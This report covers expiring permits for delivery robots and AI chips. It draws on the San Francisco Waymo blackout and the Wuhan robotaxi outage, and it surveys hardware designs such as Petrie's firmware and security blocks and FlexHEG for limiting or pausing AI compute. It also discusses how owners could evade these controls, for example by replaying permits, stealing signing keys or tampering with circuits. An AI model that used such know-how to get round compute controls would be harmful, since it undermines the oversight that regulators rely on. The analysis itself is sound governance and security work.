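On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark lights that day, but that their requests for confirmation created a backlog.

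Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars had few problems in the first hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose well above normal, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for replies. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself.

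Some accounts mistake the number of stops for the number of cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a public hearing. Waymo's figure also includes waits in ordinary traffic, so it overstates how often cars blocked a road because of the dark traffic lights. SFCTA's count of at least 63 manual retrievals is probably a better estimate of the number of serious cases.

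Even that number of cars caused harm. The city's filing, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo car was in its way. Other cars blocked fire crews on two calls, and one transit vehicle was delayed 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. Reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, so refusing new passengers did not clear the streets. SFMTA cautions that its records are incomplete and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

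Even a small overload can create such a backlog. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Suppose all 70 are on duty and each request takes one minute. If 75 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 5 a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and each new request takes more than four minutes to reach an assistant. A permit service can fail the same way when thousands of robots retry after an outage.

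Most of the San Francisco cars could continue as soon as they received an answer. If their permits had expired while the permit service was down, all 829 would have needed a tow or a new permit. That is about 13 times the number Waymo had to retrieve.

The stop in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026 may be closer to a lost renewal. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that more than 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service halted in traffic. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports that some stayed inside for nearly two hours.

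*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes the stop to lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a programmed response to stop on the spot. It gives no source, so this explanation is uncertain. The commentary also describes a draft national standard that would require a car to handle unstable communications or failed remote assistance with its own systems. That requirement would also be sensible for a car whose permission can expire.

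The failure affected Baidu's service for months and delayed its competitors' plans. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that passengers in some outer districts of Wuhan could book the cars again in August, but Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong. China also stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to unnamed people cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*.

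Stopped cars can also block the tow trucks sent to remove them. After San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, several autonomous vehicles stalled in heavy traffic, and some reportedly ran out of battery. Tow trucks could not get through, and some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. A permit could run out in a jam like this. A car that set off with an hour's margin would need an extension if it was still in traffic three hours later.

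Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November after several cars had caused traffic jams on flooded streets. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others in the December blackout, so an operator may have to free particular cars first. Such blocking is the main reason to think that harm grows faster than the number of stopped vehicles. Ten cars stopped at one junction can block the trucks sent to collect them, which makes them more harmful than ten small obstructions on separate streets.

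### Limiting the damage

Staggering gives the operator time, but a long enough outage still stops every robot. A second issuer, which is another permit service with its own signing key that the robots already accept, can prevent this. It needs a different hosting company, certificates that expire on different dates, and a separate way for staff to sign in. During the Microsoft 365 outage, some administrators could not reach their own console because it depended on the system that had failed.

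Suppose the main service has an outage of more than three days once in ten years, and the second issuer fails 1 time in 20 when the company needs it. The robots would then lose both services once in 200 years. But if a tenth of the outages have a cause that affects both, such as an error in shared software, the robots would lose both about once in 70 years. The company should also send perhaps 5% of ordinary renewals through the second issuer every day. Otherwise, it may not discover that the second issuer is broken until the main service fails.

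A second issuer makes missed stops more likely. Thieves can steal either issuer's key or deceive either service, and an order to withdraw permission has to reach both. If the second issuer loses contact with the main one, its list of stolen robots goes out of date. Limiting the second issuer to one-day permits during an outage would reduce the extra risk.

An emergency extension is simpler. The company prepares a message that adds, for example, two days to every permit except those of robots it has reported stolen, and signs it with a key that it keeps offline. The robots accept the message over any channel, including depot wifi or a technician's phone. If it reaches 95% of the fleet before the permits run out, a four-day outage stops 500 robots instead of 10,000. Each robot must accept each extension only once.

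Robots must extend their permits only when they receive a message that a thief cannot forge. If they extended their own permits whenever they could not reach the service, a thief could get an extension by blocking the signal.

Stopping in stages reduces the harm when the other measures fail. Waymo did this on the evening of the blackout, when it told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots "in waves". A robot with an expiring permit could do the same without waiting for an order. If it has three days left when it first misses a renewal, it could work normally for two of them, then finish its delivery and go to a depot, where stopping does little harm, before the permit expires.

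Staggered renewals help here too, because only 417 robots would leave for the depots each hour. If they had all renewed at 3 a.m., all 10,000 would leave at once, and depots that can take in 1,000 an hour would have queues for ten hours. The drawback is lost work, since in an outage of two and a half days, 5,000 robots would go home even though the service came back before any permit expired.

Software errors need a different kind of staging. The company can install each new version on 100 robots first and wait a week before sending it to the other 9,900. This catches errors that appear soon after installation, but not an error tied to a later date, which would affect all 10,000 robots on the same day.

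### Testing for both errors

An ordinary acceptance test would not catch a certificate due to expire in a year, as O2's experience showed. The company needs tests that make permits expire and renewals fail. Five such tests cover most of the known problems.

1. Move the clocks forward. Testers build an isolated copy of the system, including the permit service, and set every clock to just before each date on the company's list. They then let the date pass. They should include 19 January 2038, when a signed 32-bit count of seconds since 1970 overflows. Changing the date won't reveal a counter that overflows after months of continuous running, so they also have to set such counters close to their limits.
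2. Cut the network. Testers disconnect robots at random times and check that each one lasts at least *D* and no longer than its permit and grace period. They repeat the test with a service that answers slowly or rejects every request, because software often handles these cases differently from silence. Another run reconnects 10,000 simulated robots at the same moment.
3. Wake a unit after long storage. The robot should have a dead clock battery, old software and only the previous trust anchor. It passes if it can find the right time and renew without help, or with no more help than the manual describes.
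4. Recover an expired unit. A technician who did not design the robot tries to restart it with the tools and instructions that customers have. One run should follow a factory reset, since resets made the Chromecast harder to repair.
5. Restore a lost renewal service. Staff rebuild the service on new machines from backups and measure how long it takes. If they need four days and *D* is three, many robots will stop. They should also check the permit numbers. A server restored from yesterday's backup may issue permit number 57 again to a robot that has already used it, and the robot will refuse.

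These tests mostly look for wrongful stops. Each needs a counterpart in which a tester tries to keep a robot running after its permit has expired, for example by restarting it repeatedly, setting its clock back, replaying an old permit, or holding a connection open past the end date. The last method was the loophole in the iSTAR door controllers.

The San Francisco events suggest testing outside the laboratory as well. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and exercises with city agencies to test those plans. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued after the blackout that regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. In the same article, Missy Cummings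 of George Mason University called for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure. For a fleet whose permissions can expire, the exercise should include the telephone line for emergency services, since the event that stops the vehicles also leads to calls on that line.

Existing standards cover parts of this work. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, limits how often a safety function may fail when needed. For a function needed no more than once a year, its level 2 allows an average failure rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and level 3 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The landmine limit of 1 in 1,000 lies on the boundary between the two levels. The standard also requires designers to consider common-cause failures, and ISO 26262 applies a similar approach to road vehicles. NIST's SP 1800-16 describes how an organisation can inventory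 its server certificates, monitor their expiry dates and automate replacement.

These safety standards concentrate on dangerous failures. If the robot could stop on a crossing, a wrongful stop is also dangerous and belongs in the same calculation, though a designer may be tempted to treat it as a nuisance.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a robot has a probability *p* of failing to stop when its permit expires. The chance that it stops correctly in all of *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 1%, the chance of 299 trials without a failure would be just under 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 299 trials can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure. Dividing 3 by the target failure rate gives the approximate number of trials needed.

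| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

Testers have to set the number of trials in advance. A tester who keeps adding trials after each failure until the results look good will eventually pass a bad design.

Ordinary operation produces too few cases to measure how often robots fail to stop. If the company withdraws permission from 20 stolen robots a year, it will need about 150 years to collect 2,995 cases, and it may never find out what happened to many of those robots. In a bench test, 50 control units can each go through 60 expiries, giving 3,000 trials in two and a half days if testers shorten the permits to an hour. Tests with shortened permits may miss faults that take days to develop, so some units should run for the full permit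 period.

Testing two safeguards separately takes fewer trials than testing the complete device. To support the landmine limit, 29 successful trials of the self-destruction mechanism and 299 of the backup would replace 2,995 trials of the complete mine. This approach assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, which separate tests can't show. Confidence in the combined failure rate may also be below 95%. Some trials of the complete device are still necessary.

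The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand expiries on the same software version, all with the clock set to 2027, provide almost no evidence about an error that appears in 2030. If 10,000 robots renew successfully every day for a year, they produce 3.65 million successes but only one year of evidence about the permit service. If the service had no outage longer than three days in that year, the company can claim with 95% confidence only that such outages happen fewer than three times a year. To claim fewer than one every ten years with the same confidence, it would need 30 years without such an outage.

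The company therefore can't prove that fleet-wide stops are rare enough by counting them. It can run an exercise every few months, with different staff each time, to measure how long they take to restore the service. If they have taken less than a day in each of ten unannounced exercises, a three-day margin is reasonable for the kinds of failure they practised.

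## Permits for AI chips

An AI chip in a data centre is in some ways easier to stop than a delivery robot. It stays in one place, with power, a network and staff nearby, and it can't block a road when it stops. But a permit may have to work against the wishes of the chip's owner, who can open the case and study the hardware for years. A training run may use thousands of chips together, so a few failed renewals can interrupt the whole run.

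No AI chip in use appears to need a regulator's permit to run. Researchers have published several designs, with estimates of their size and cost, but no results from a working product.

### A permit that firmware checks

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest design. A manufacturer could send it as a firmware update, even to chips that customers already own. The permit is a small file that the regulator signs. It contains one chip's identity number, a permit number, and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces the chip's circuits.

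1. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature.
2. The firmware looks in the chip's memory for a permit. It accepts one only if the chip number matches, the permit number is higher than any it has used before, the allowance is a sensible figure (not a negative one, for example), and the signature matches the regulator's public key.
3. If there is no such permit, the chip reports this and does no computing until it receives one.
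4. If there is one, the chip records the permit's number as used and then adds the cycles to its meter.
5. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another permit.

Petrie's sample permit allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip that runs at 2 billion cycles a second uses them up in 5.8 days. At half that speed they last 11.6 days, so the regulator knows how much work it has allowed but not when the chip will stop. The owner can load several permits in advance, and the chip moves from one to the next without a break.

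Petrie chose to meter clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time. O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities a chip could meter, including energy, memory transfers and data sent between chips. A limit on data sent between chips would mainly restrict jobs that need many chips. Petrie's aim is simpler, to switch the whole chip on or off.

In the basic design, a chip loses the rest of its permit when the power goes off. If a data centre has a power cut one day into a 5.8-day permit, the owner loses 4.8 days of running time on every chip. Shorter permits would reduce the loss, but the chip needs a tamper-resistant record of each permit it has used. Petrie suggests using spare fuses for this record and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of them. If each permit uses one fuse, a chip with 100 fuses needs permits of at least about 18 days to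 last five years. Restarts also use up fuses, because each restart needs a new permit, and a chip with no fuses left could never accept another permit.

A chip without secure memory could instead renew its permit each time it starts, by sending a nonce and checking the signed reply, but then it can't restart while the regulator's service is down.

### What the hardware has to provide

A permit check in firmware is only useful if the owner can't replace the firmware. The chip has to verify the manufacturer's signature on its firmware at every start. It also needs *rollback protection*, a stored minimum version number that can only rise, so that the owner can't reinstall firmware from before the permits began. If engineers find a flaw in one version, the update that fixes it must also raise the minimum, or the flawed version will still run.

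Petrie rates these two protections and the secure memory as highly important. Three other features would help:

- *Attestation*, a signed report from the chip about its own state, lets a regulator confirm that the chip has the new firmware. It can also show that the owner has used earlier permits and isn't saving them for a time when the regulator stops issuing more.
- Several meters make it harder to falsify the count. If they disagree, the chip has to do something drastic, such as discarding the rest of its allowance, so a faulty meter can also cause a wrongful stop.
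- Seals or sensors can show an inspector that somebody has opened the chip's housing.

Nvidia's product description for the H100, a widely used AI chip, lists signature checks and rollback protection. Petrie infers from this that the H100 has the essential features, but the description doesn't show how much secure memory is free, and such an inference is much weaker evidence than a trial.

Petrie estimated that a team could build a first version of the permit system in three months and a more robust one in six. This is probably simpler than building the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some chips in 2021, because a permit system does not have to recognise what the chip is calculating. But only the manufacturer can sign the firmware, so an outside team can't deploy the system.

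### Thousands of small locks

Firmware alone gives little protection against someone who tampers with the circuits. Petrie's 2025 design spreads the permit check over thousands of small circuits called *security blocks*. Each block controls a minor but necessary function of the chip. One might add numbers, while another might send data left or right depending on the first digit of the data's address.

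A block's allowance is zero whenever the power comes on. Each block renews separately, using its own random nonce and a signed reply from the authorizer, the body that issues permits. The chip's owner usually relays the messages. A valid permit increases the allowance, and each operation reduces it by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong.

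An attacker who wanted to use the chip without permits would have to get past most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual problem in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. The argument depends on the blocks not sharing a flaw, so Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of block, with different algorithms, and checking the finished layout for any path that avoids them all.

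The blocks take up little room. The circuit that checks a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, at roughly four transistors each. With its other parts, each block has about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) considers 40,000 transistors too few. Experience with bank cards suggests that protecting such a small circuit against attackers who monitor its power use or deliberately disturb its voltage takes extra area, power and design effort. But even if each block were four times as large, 10,000 of them would take up only 2% of the chip, so the extra power and design work are probably more serious obstacles than the area.

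Reliability could be harder to achieve. Just as either of the paired timers can stop the robot, any one of a chip's thousands of blocks can spoil its work. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, and every block renews once a day. That makes 36.5 billion renewals a year, so to have no more than one permanent failure a year, the failure rate has to be below 1 in 36.5 billion. A block can retry after a brief disturbance, but not after a permanent defect. Petrie accepts that flawed blocks could stop legitimate use and expects the usual chip-testing methods to control the risk.

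A failed renewal is more disruptive in a large training run, because the other chips may have to wait or go back to the last saved point. If 99.99% of chips renew on time each day, there is a 63% chance that at least one chip in a cluster of 10,000 fails to renew on any given day. The operator therefore needs to keep spare chips ready as well as renew early.

### Daily permits for five years

In Petrie's main design, a block doesn't have to store a record of past permits, because it generates a new random nonce each time. One variant avoids the random number generator and builds each nonce from the block's own number and a count of the permits the block has used. The block records each permit in one bit of *antifuse* memory, which a high voltage changes permanently, so five years of daily permits take 1,825 bits per block.

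Petrie allows 2,000 bits for this, which leaves 175 spare. Each restart returns the allowance to zero, which can use up one extra permit. The spare bits therefore cover about 35 restarts a year. That is enough for a well-run data centre but perhaps not for a laboratory that restarts its machines every day.

The main design relies on a nonce never repeating. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Petrie calculates that a million chips, with two permits a day for each block, would use 36 trillion permits over five years. That total implies 10,000 blocks per chip, but the printed calculation uses 1,000, which would give a tenth as many permits. With the larger total, the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵. The chance that any two of the 36 trillion match is about 2 in a trillion, provided the generators are random.

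Another kind of block uses no cryptography, in case somebody finds a way to break the signatures. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authorizer a copy. For each permit, the authorizer must supply 50 of these bits, which the block chooses at random. These blocks renew monthly because daily permits would soon reveal the whole secret. Petrie allows for 100 permits in five years. By then an eavesdropper could have learned 5,000 bits, or half the secret, and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. The design therefore also relies on a delay between attempts. If the delay is one second, trying all 2²⁵ combinations takes about 388 days.

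The authorizer has more work than any one block because it signs permits for all of them. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, it must sign 10 billion permits a day, or about 116,000 every second. Signing a whole list of nonces at once would reduce the number of signatures, but each block would then need extra circuits to confirm that its own nonce was on the list.

The chip also has to send out the nonces. Ten thousand 128-bit nonces take up 160 kilobytes. Petrie's estimate of about 10 kilobytes suits a chip with fewer than 1,000 blocks. Either amount is tiny for an ordinary network. But some data centres keep their machines off the internet to protect secret models, and an inspector can't distinguish a random nonce from smuggled encrypted data. Such a site would need strong evidence that the blocks send nothing but nonces.

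### One guarded processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which seals each AI chip in a heavily protected enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. This processor alone does the checking. All data going in or out passes through it, and it can block the AI chip from working. Trying to open the enclosure erases the secret keys inside and can, if the owner or regulator has chosen this option, destroy the AI chip.

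The guarantee processor can do more than a counter. It might require a permit only for very large training runs, or for a particular run, and let other work continue. It can also require regular updates. In one example, the processor blocks the chip unless the owner installs new firmware every three months, a period the authorities can change. As with any rule that ties renewal to updates, a failed update would stop a working chip.

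A single processor is easier to shield than thousands of exposed blocks, but Ansari points out that it is also a single point of failure. It would handle all the chip's traffic, and nobody has published measurements of how much this would slow the chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that data centres would tolerate an extra cost of 1–2% ordinarily, 5% if a regulation required the system, and 20% with strong support from senior decision-makers. They describe these figures as a rough guess.

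The enclosure must produce few false alarms, because mistaking a knock during maintenance for an attack could ruin an expensive chip. The designers also want the circuit that detects tampering to be separate from the guarantee processor, so that an intruder can't trigger it remotely and destroy a whole data centre's chips.

### Slowing the chip or limiting its work

A chip doesn't have to stop completely when its permit runs out. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND, an American research organisation, in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. RAND compared it with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that makes customers buy a licence to unlock some processor functions. That product shows that customers will accept licences built into hardware, but not that the licences would stop an owner determined to bypass them.

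At 1% of licensed speed, it takes 100 unlicensed chips to do the work of one licensed chip. A training run that lasts 30 days on licensed chips would take more than eight years on the same number of unlicensed ones. Staff could still run tests and request a permit. But a hospital whose software normally keeps one chip busy would need 100, so for that customer the slowdown is close to a complete shutdown.

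FlexHEG's equivalent is a *baseline ruleset*, a list of work that a chip may do without a permit. It could allow chips to work in small groups with a slow connection to the outside, or allow specific programs that an authority has permanently approved. The hospital could then run its approved model at full speed. Petrie and colleagues compare the baseline to a bill of rights because it limits the power of whoever issues the permits.

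The baseline can weaken export control if it covers popular AI models, because a smuggler can then keep earning money from a chip without a permit and may not care that it can't train new models. Approval of a model is also hard to withdraw if the model later proves dangerous, since an owner who doesn't need a permit has little reason to install corrections. The 1% limit removes most of a stolen chip's value but does more harm to an honest owner whose renewal fails.

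| Design | Where the check runs | What happens when the permit runs out | What its safety depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie's firmware design, 2024 | The chip's existing firmware | The chip halts until it has a new permit | Signed firmware, rollback protection and secure memory |
| Petrie's security blocks, 2025 | Thousands of circuits across the chip | Each block stops its function, so calculations fail | Blocks that don't share a flaw and very rarely fail |
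| FlexHEG | One processor in a sealed enclosure | The chip stops or falls back to a baseline ruleset | The enclosure and the guarantee processor |
| RAND's variant | The chip | Performance falls to 1% | A speed limit that the owner can't remove |

### How close the designs are to use

Ansari rates each mechanism as "deployable now", "near-term", "requires research and development", or "speculative". "Near-term" means that engineers could build it without fundamental research. "Requires research and development" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype.

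| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Deployable now |
| Location checks by software | Near-term |
| Permit checks built on existing commercial security features | Near-term |
| Permit checks that resist a state with physical access to the chip | Requires research and development |
| Secure metering on the chip | Requires research and development |
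| Off-switches built into the hardware | Requires research and development |
| Slowing or disabling a chip remotely | Requires research and development; politically speculative |
| Training runs that need approval from several parties | Speculative |

Ansari based the ratings on published literature, not tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The survey could have missed a company's private prototype. Even so, the table suggests that a regulator could soon require cooperative customers to use something like Petrie's firmware design, but could not yet rely on it against a government.

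Ansari repeats an estimate from the 2024 CNAS report that the chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take 4 more years before enough of them were in use. If work had begun in April 2026, enough chips would be in use between late 2031 and the spring of 2034.

Petrie and Aarne reach a similar range by a different method. They allow 1 to 4 years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years until older chips are too weak to compete at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. For the second range, they assume that the stock of computing power keeps growing as fast as it has been. If growth slows, older chips without permits will remain useful for longer.

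FlexHEG's designers also wanted it to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they estimated that new chip designs begun in April 2025 could not displace the old ones before the end of 2028. Only firmware or add-on parts could have met the goal. One option is to replace each server's network card with one that also acts as the guarantee processor. A company other than the chip's maker might be able to build this card. Add-on parts are easier to detach, though, so they would also need an enclosure.

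A few companies, chiefly TSMC, Samsung and Intel, make nearly all the most advanced processors, so a handful of governments can require a new feature in almost all of them. Ansari sees a drawback to waiting, because if China or others build their own advanced factories before governments require permits, the requirement will cover a smaller share of the world's chips.

### The case for chip permits

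Permits would make smuggled chips far less valuable. Suppose thieves divert a chip with one of Petrie's 5.8-day permits running and three more stored. If the regulator learns of the theft and issues no more permits, the chip can work for about 23 days, compared with perhaps five years today. Export officials would not have to persuade another country to seize the chip.

A smuggler could hide the diversion and keep applying for permits in the original customer's name. Petrie suggests random inspections to prevent this. If 5% of a customer's chips are missing, an inspector who asks to see 60 chips chosen at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. The regulator could then refuse permits for the missing chips.

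The trade is large enough to justify some expense. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites analysts' estimates that more than a million of Nvidia's deliberately weakened chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. It also reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. Permits could have restricted the Nvidia chips, but probably not Huawei's, because a company that orders its own design can leave out the security blocks.

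Supporters also want a way to pause AI development in an emergency. If a laboratory discovered that a common training method produced dangerous systems, regulators could stop issuing permits for large runs everywhere, including at sites that a stop order would not reach. Permits also apply to each chip separately, so they still work when developers spread a training run over many sites. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents.

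A pause would take effect only as existing permits ran out, and it wouldn't affect older chips or new ones made without the mechanism. Petrie and colleagues concede that a state with its own chip factories could gradually leave an international agreement by producing unrestricted chips again.

The mechanism can be useful even if it can be broken. Petrie's 2025 design has to withstand a secret billion-dollar project to unlock at least 10,000 chips, with a budget of up to $100,000 for each. The main requirement is therefore that unlocking one chip should not make the next much cheaper to unlock. Ansari proposes a similar standard, under which evasion should cost companies and criminal groups more than compliance, and an attack by a state should leave evidence that inspectors can find.

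### Power over other countries' chips

A country that buys chips with permits gives the government that issues them the means to stop its data centres. During a trade dispute, that government could withhold renewals from hospitals and banks as easily as from smugglers. Even if it never did so, the possibility could influence the buyer's decisions. Ansari expects many states to find this unacceptable and therefore rates remote disablement as politically speculative. Nuclear inspection is an imperfect model for remote disablement, because the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of member states and can't switch off their reactors.

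Buyers may respond by choosing other chips. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman, compares proposed American chip rules with a law he voted for in 1998. That law put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of the restrictions. The column adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

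The satellite case is a warning, since a remote off-switch would be a stronger reason to avoid American parts than extra paperwork. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence. Huawei's sales grew while the United States was restricting the supply of chips and no permit system existed, so the figures show only that customers turn to a rival when they can't buy the American product. No one yet knows how many would refuse an American product they could buy with a permit attached. Petrie argues that permits might even widen the market, if governments allowed sales to customers who can't buy the chips now.

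Requiring several signatures would reduce one government's power. Petrie and colleagues discuss permits that need approval from any one of a group of governments, from a majority, or from all of them. If one signature is enough, a single friendly government can keep the chips running, so a pause requires every member to agree. If all must sign, any member can stop everyone's chips by not signing.

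The FlexHEG proposal acknowledges that a global system for controlling computing power would have significant potential for abuse. A milder version of FlexHEG only verifies how owners use their chips and cannot block any use. Another version lets an owner accept a rule for a fixed period but lets nobody impose one. Neither version would stop a stolen chip, but buyers would find both easier to accept.

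Chip makers could also abuse power over permits. Petrie recommends that they not decide who gets one, because a company might keep approving a customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. The chip makers could still deliver permits from their existing servers after a regulator decides.

### Losing the key

Anyone who steals the signing key can create unlimited permits, which ends control over every chip that accepts permits signed with that key. If someone destroys every copy of the key, those chips can never renew their permits.

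The usual remedy for a stolen key is to replace it, but Petrie's 2025 design builds the public key into the circuits so that nobody can alter it. The chips will go on accepting permits signed with the stolen key for the rest of their working lives. In the 2024 design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer can replace it with an update after a theft. However, somebody who steals the manufacturer's own signing key could also replace the regulator's public key with their own.

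Petrie recommends secure hardware for storing the keys, backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several parties must sign. The signing rule affects theft and loss in opposite ways. Suppose each of three keys has a 1% chance of theft and a 1% chance of permanent loss during the chips' lifetime, all independently.

| Signatures needed | Who can stop renewals | Chance that thieves can forge permits | Chance that nobody can issue permits |
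|---|---|---|---|
| The only key | Its holder | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three | All three holders together | 3% | 1 in a million |
| Any two of three | Any two holders | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | Any one holder | 1 in a million | 3% |

The two-out-of-three rule is the only one in the table that improves on a single key in both respects. It also prevents any one government from stopping the chips alone. The three parties' independence is doubtful if they all buy the same storage hardware or answer to the same ally, so the group should be as varied as possible. The designer also has to decide what happens when a party doesn't reply, which Ansari lists as an open question for this kind of control.

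### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

American legislation is moving towards a different mechanism, which checks where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer than it is. Measurements from several servers are usually enough to identify the country. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

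With only a location check, a chip that reports from the wrong country or stops replying keeps running, and somebody has to investigate. An expired permit stops the chip but doesn't show where it is. A regulator might want both location checks and expiring permits, since a failed check is a good reason to refuse a renewal.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS, it would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, which could include export certificates and periodic location checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill would have the Commerce Department require location verification and make manufacturers report credible signs of diversion.

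The Act then became part of the negotiations over the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by 11 November 2026 the Senate's version of the bill included the Act, and the White House had discussed it without endorsing it. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that the last committee chairman whose approval the Act needed had agreed to include it in the final text. Congress still had to pass the bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

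The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, objects that the required mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall. But on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some customers outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The requirement applies to "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI computing power. Eastland reports that the software can track the location of processors for US government audits.

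Nvidia's announcement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate. The objection that the technology is untested against uncooperative users still stands, since a smuggler can avoid installing the software. The Act, as Eastland describes it, requires a location or inventory check that can prevent diversion, which is a harder requirement than an audit.

A location check becomes a form of expiry if the chip will run only after a recent successful check. Petrie and colleagues describe this option, which has most of the same difficulties as permits. A chip that can't reach a server stops, even if it hasn't moved. Whoever runs the servers can stop a particular chip by not answering its requests, unless the chip can make them anonymously or use servers run by several countries.

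None of these accounts of the Act mentions permits that expire. But the version that the House committee passed would also require the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against theft and misuse, and these could include such permits.

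## Who may withhold renewal

Whoever signs a fleet's permits can stop the fleet by not renewing them. For AI chips, the signer would probably be a government. For the invented delivery robots, it could be the company that owns them, their manufacturer, the bank that financed them, a safety regulator, or several of these together. The designer has to choose the signer early, because every robot stores a trust anchor for the signer and changing it takes a full rollover.

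### Matching the signer to the reason

The signer needs to know whether the reason for the limit still applies. An owner knows which robots have been stolen, a manufacturer is likely to be the first to learn that a navigation model fails to detect pedestrians, and a lender knows who has paid.

Signers also have their own interests. Suppose each robot earns $50 a day. An owner would lose $500,000 a day by stopping all 10,000 because of a faulty model, so the owner may be tempted to keep renewing. The manufacturer loses little when an old robot stops, and might sell a replacement.

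| Signer | What it can prevent | How it could abuse the power | If it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Use by thieves or former staff | Keeping a faulty fleet running; locking out people who hire the robots | The next owner may be unable to renew |
| Manufacturer | Use of a faulty or outdated model | Forcing subscriptions or replacements; blocking independent repairers | Every robot of that make stops |
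| Lender | Use without payment | Locking a robot over a disputed fee, or after the customer has repaid | Customers who pay on time are locked out too |
| Regulator | Unsafe or illegal use | Political pressure; punishing a critic | Lawful users stop until another authority takes over |
| Joint group | Whatever enough members agree to stop | Collusion, or a veto if all must sign | The rest can continue if enough remain to sign |

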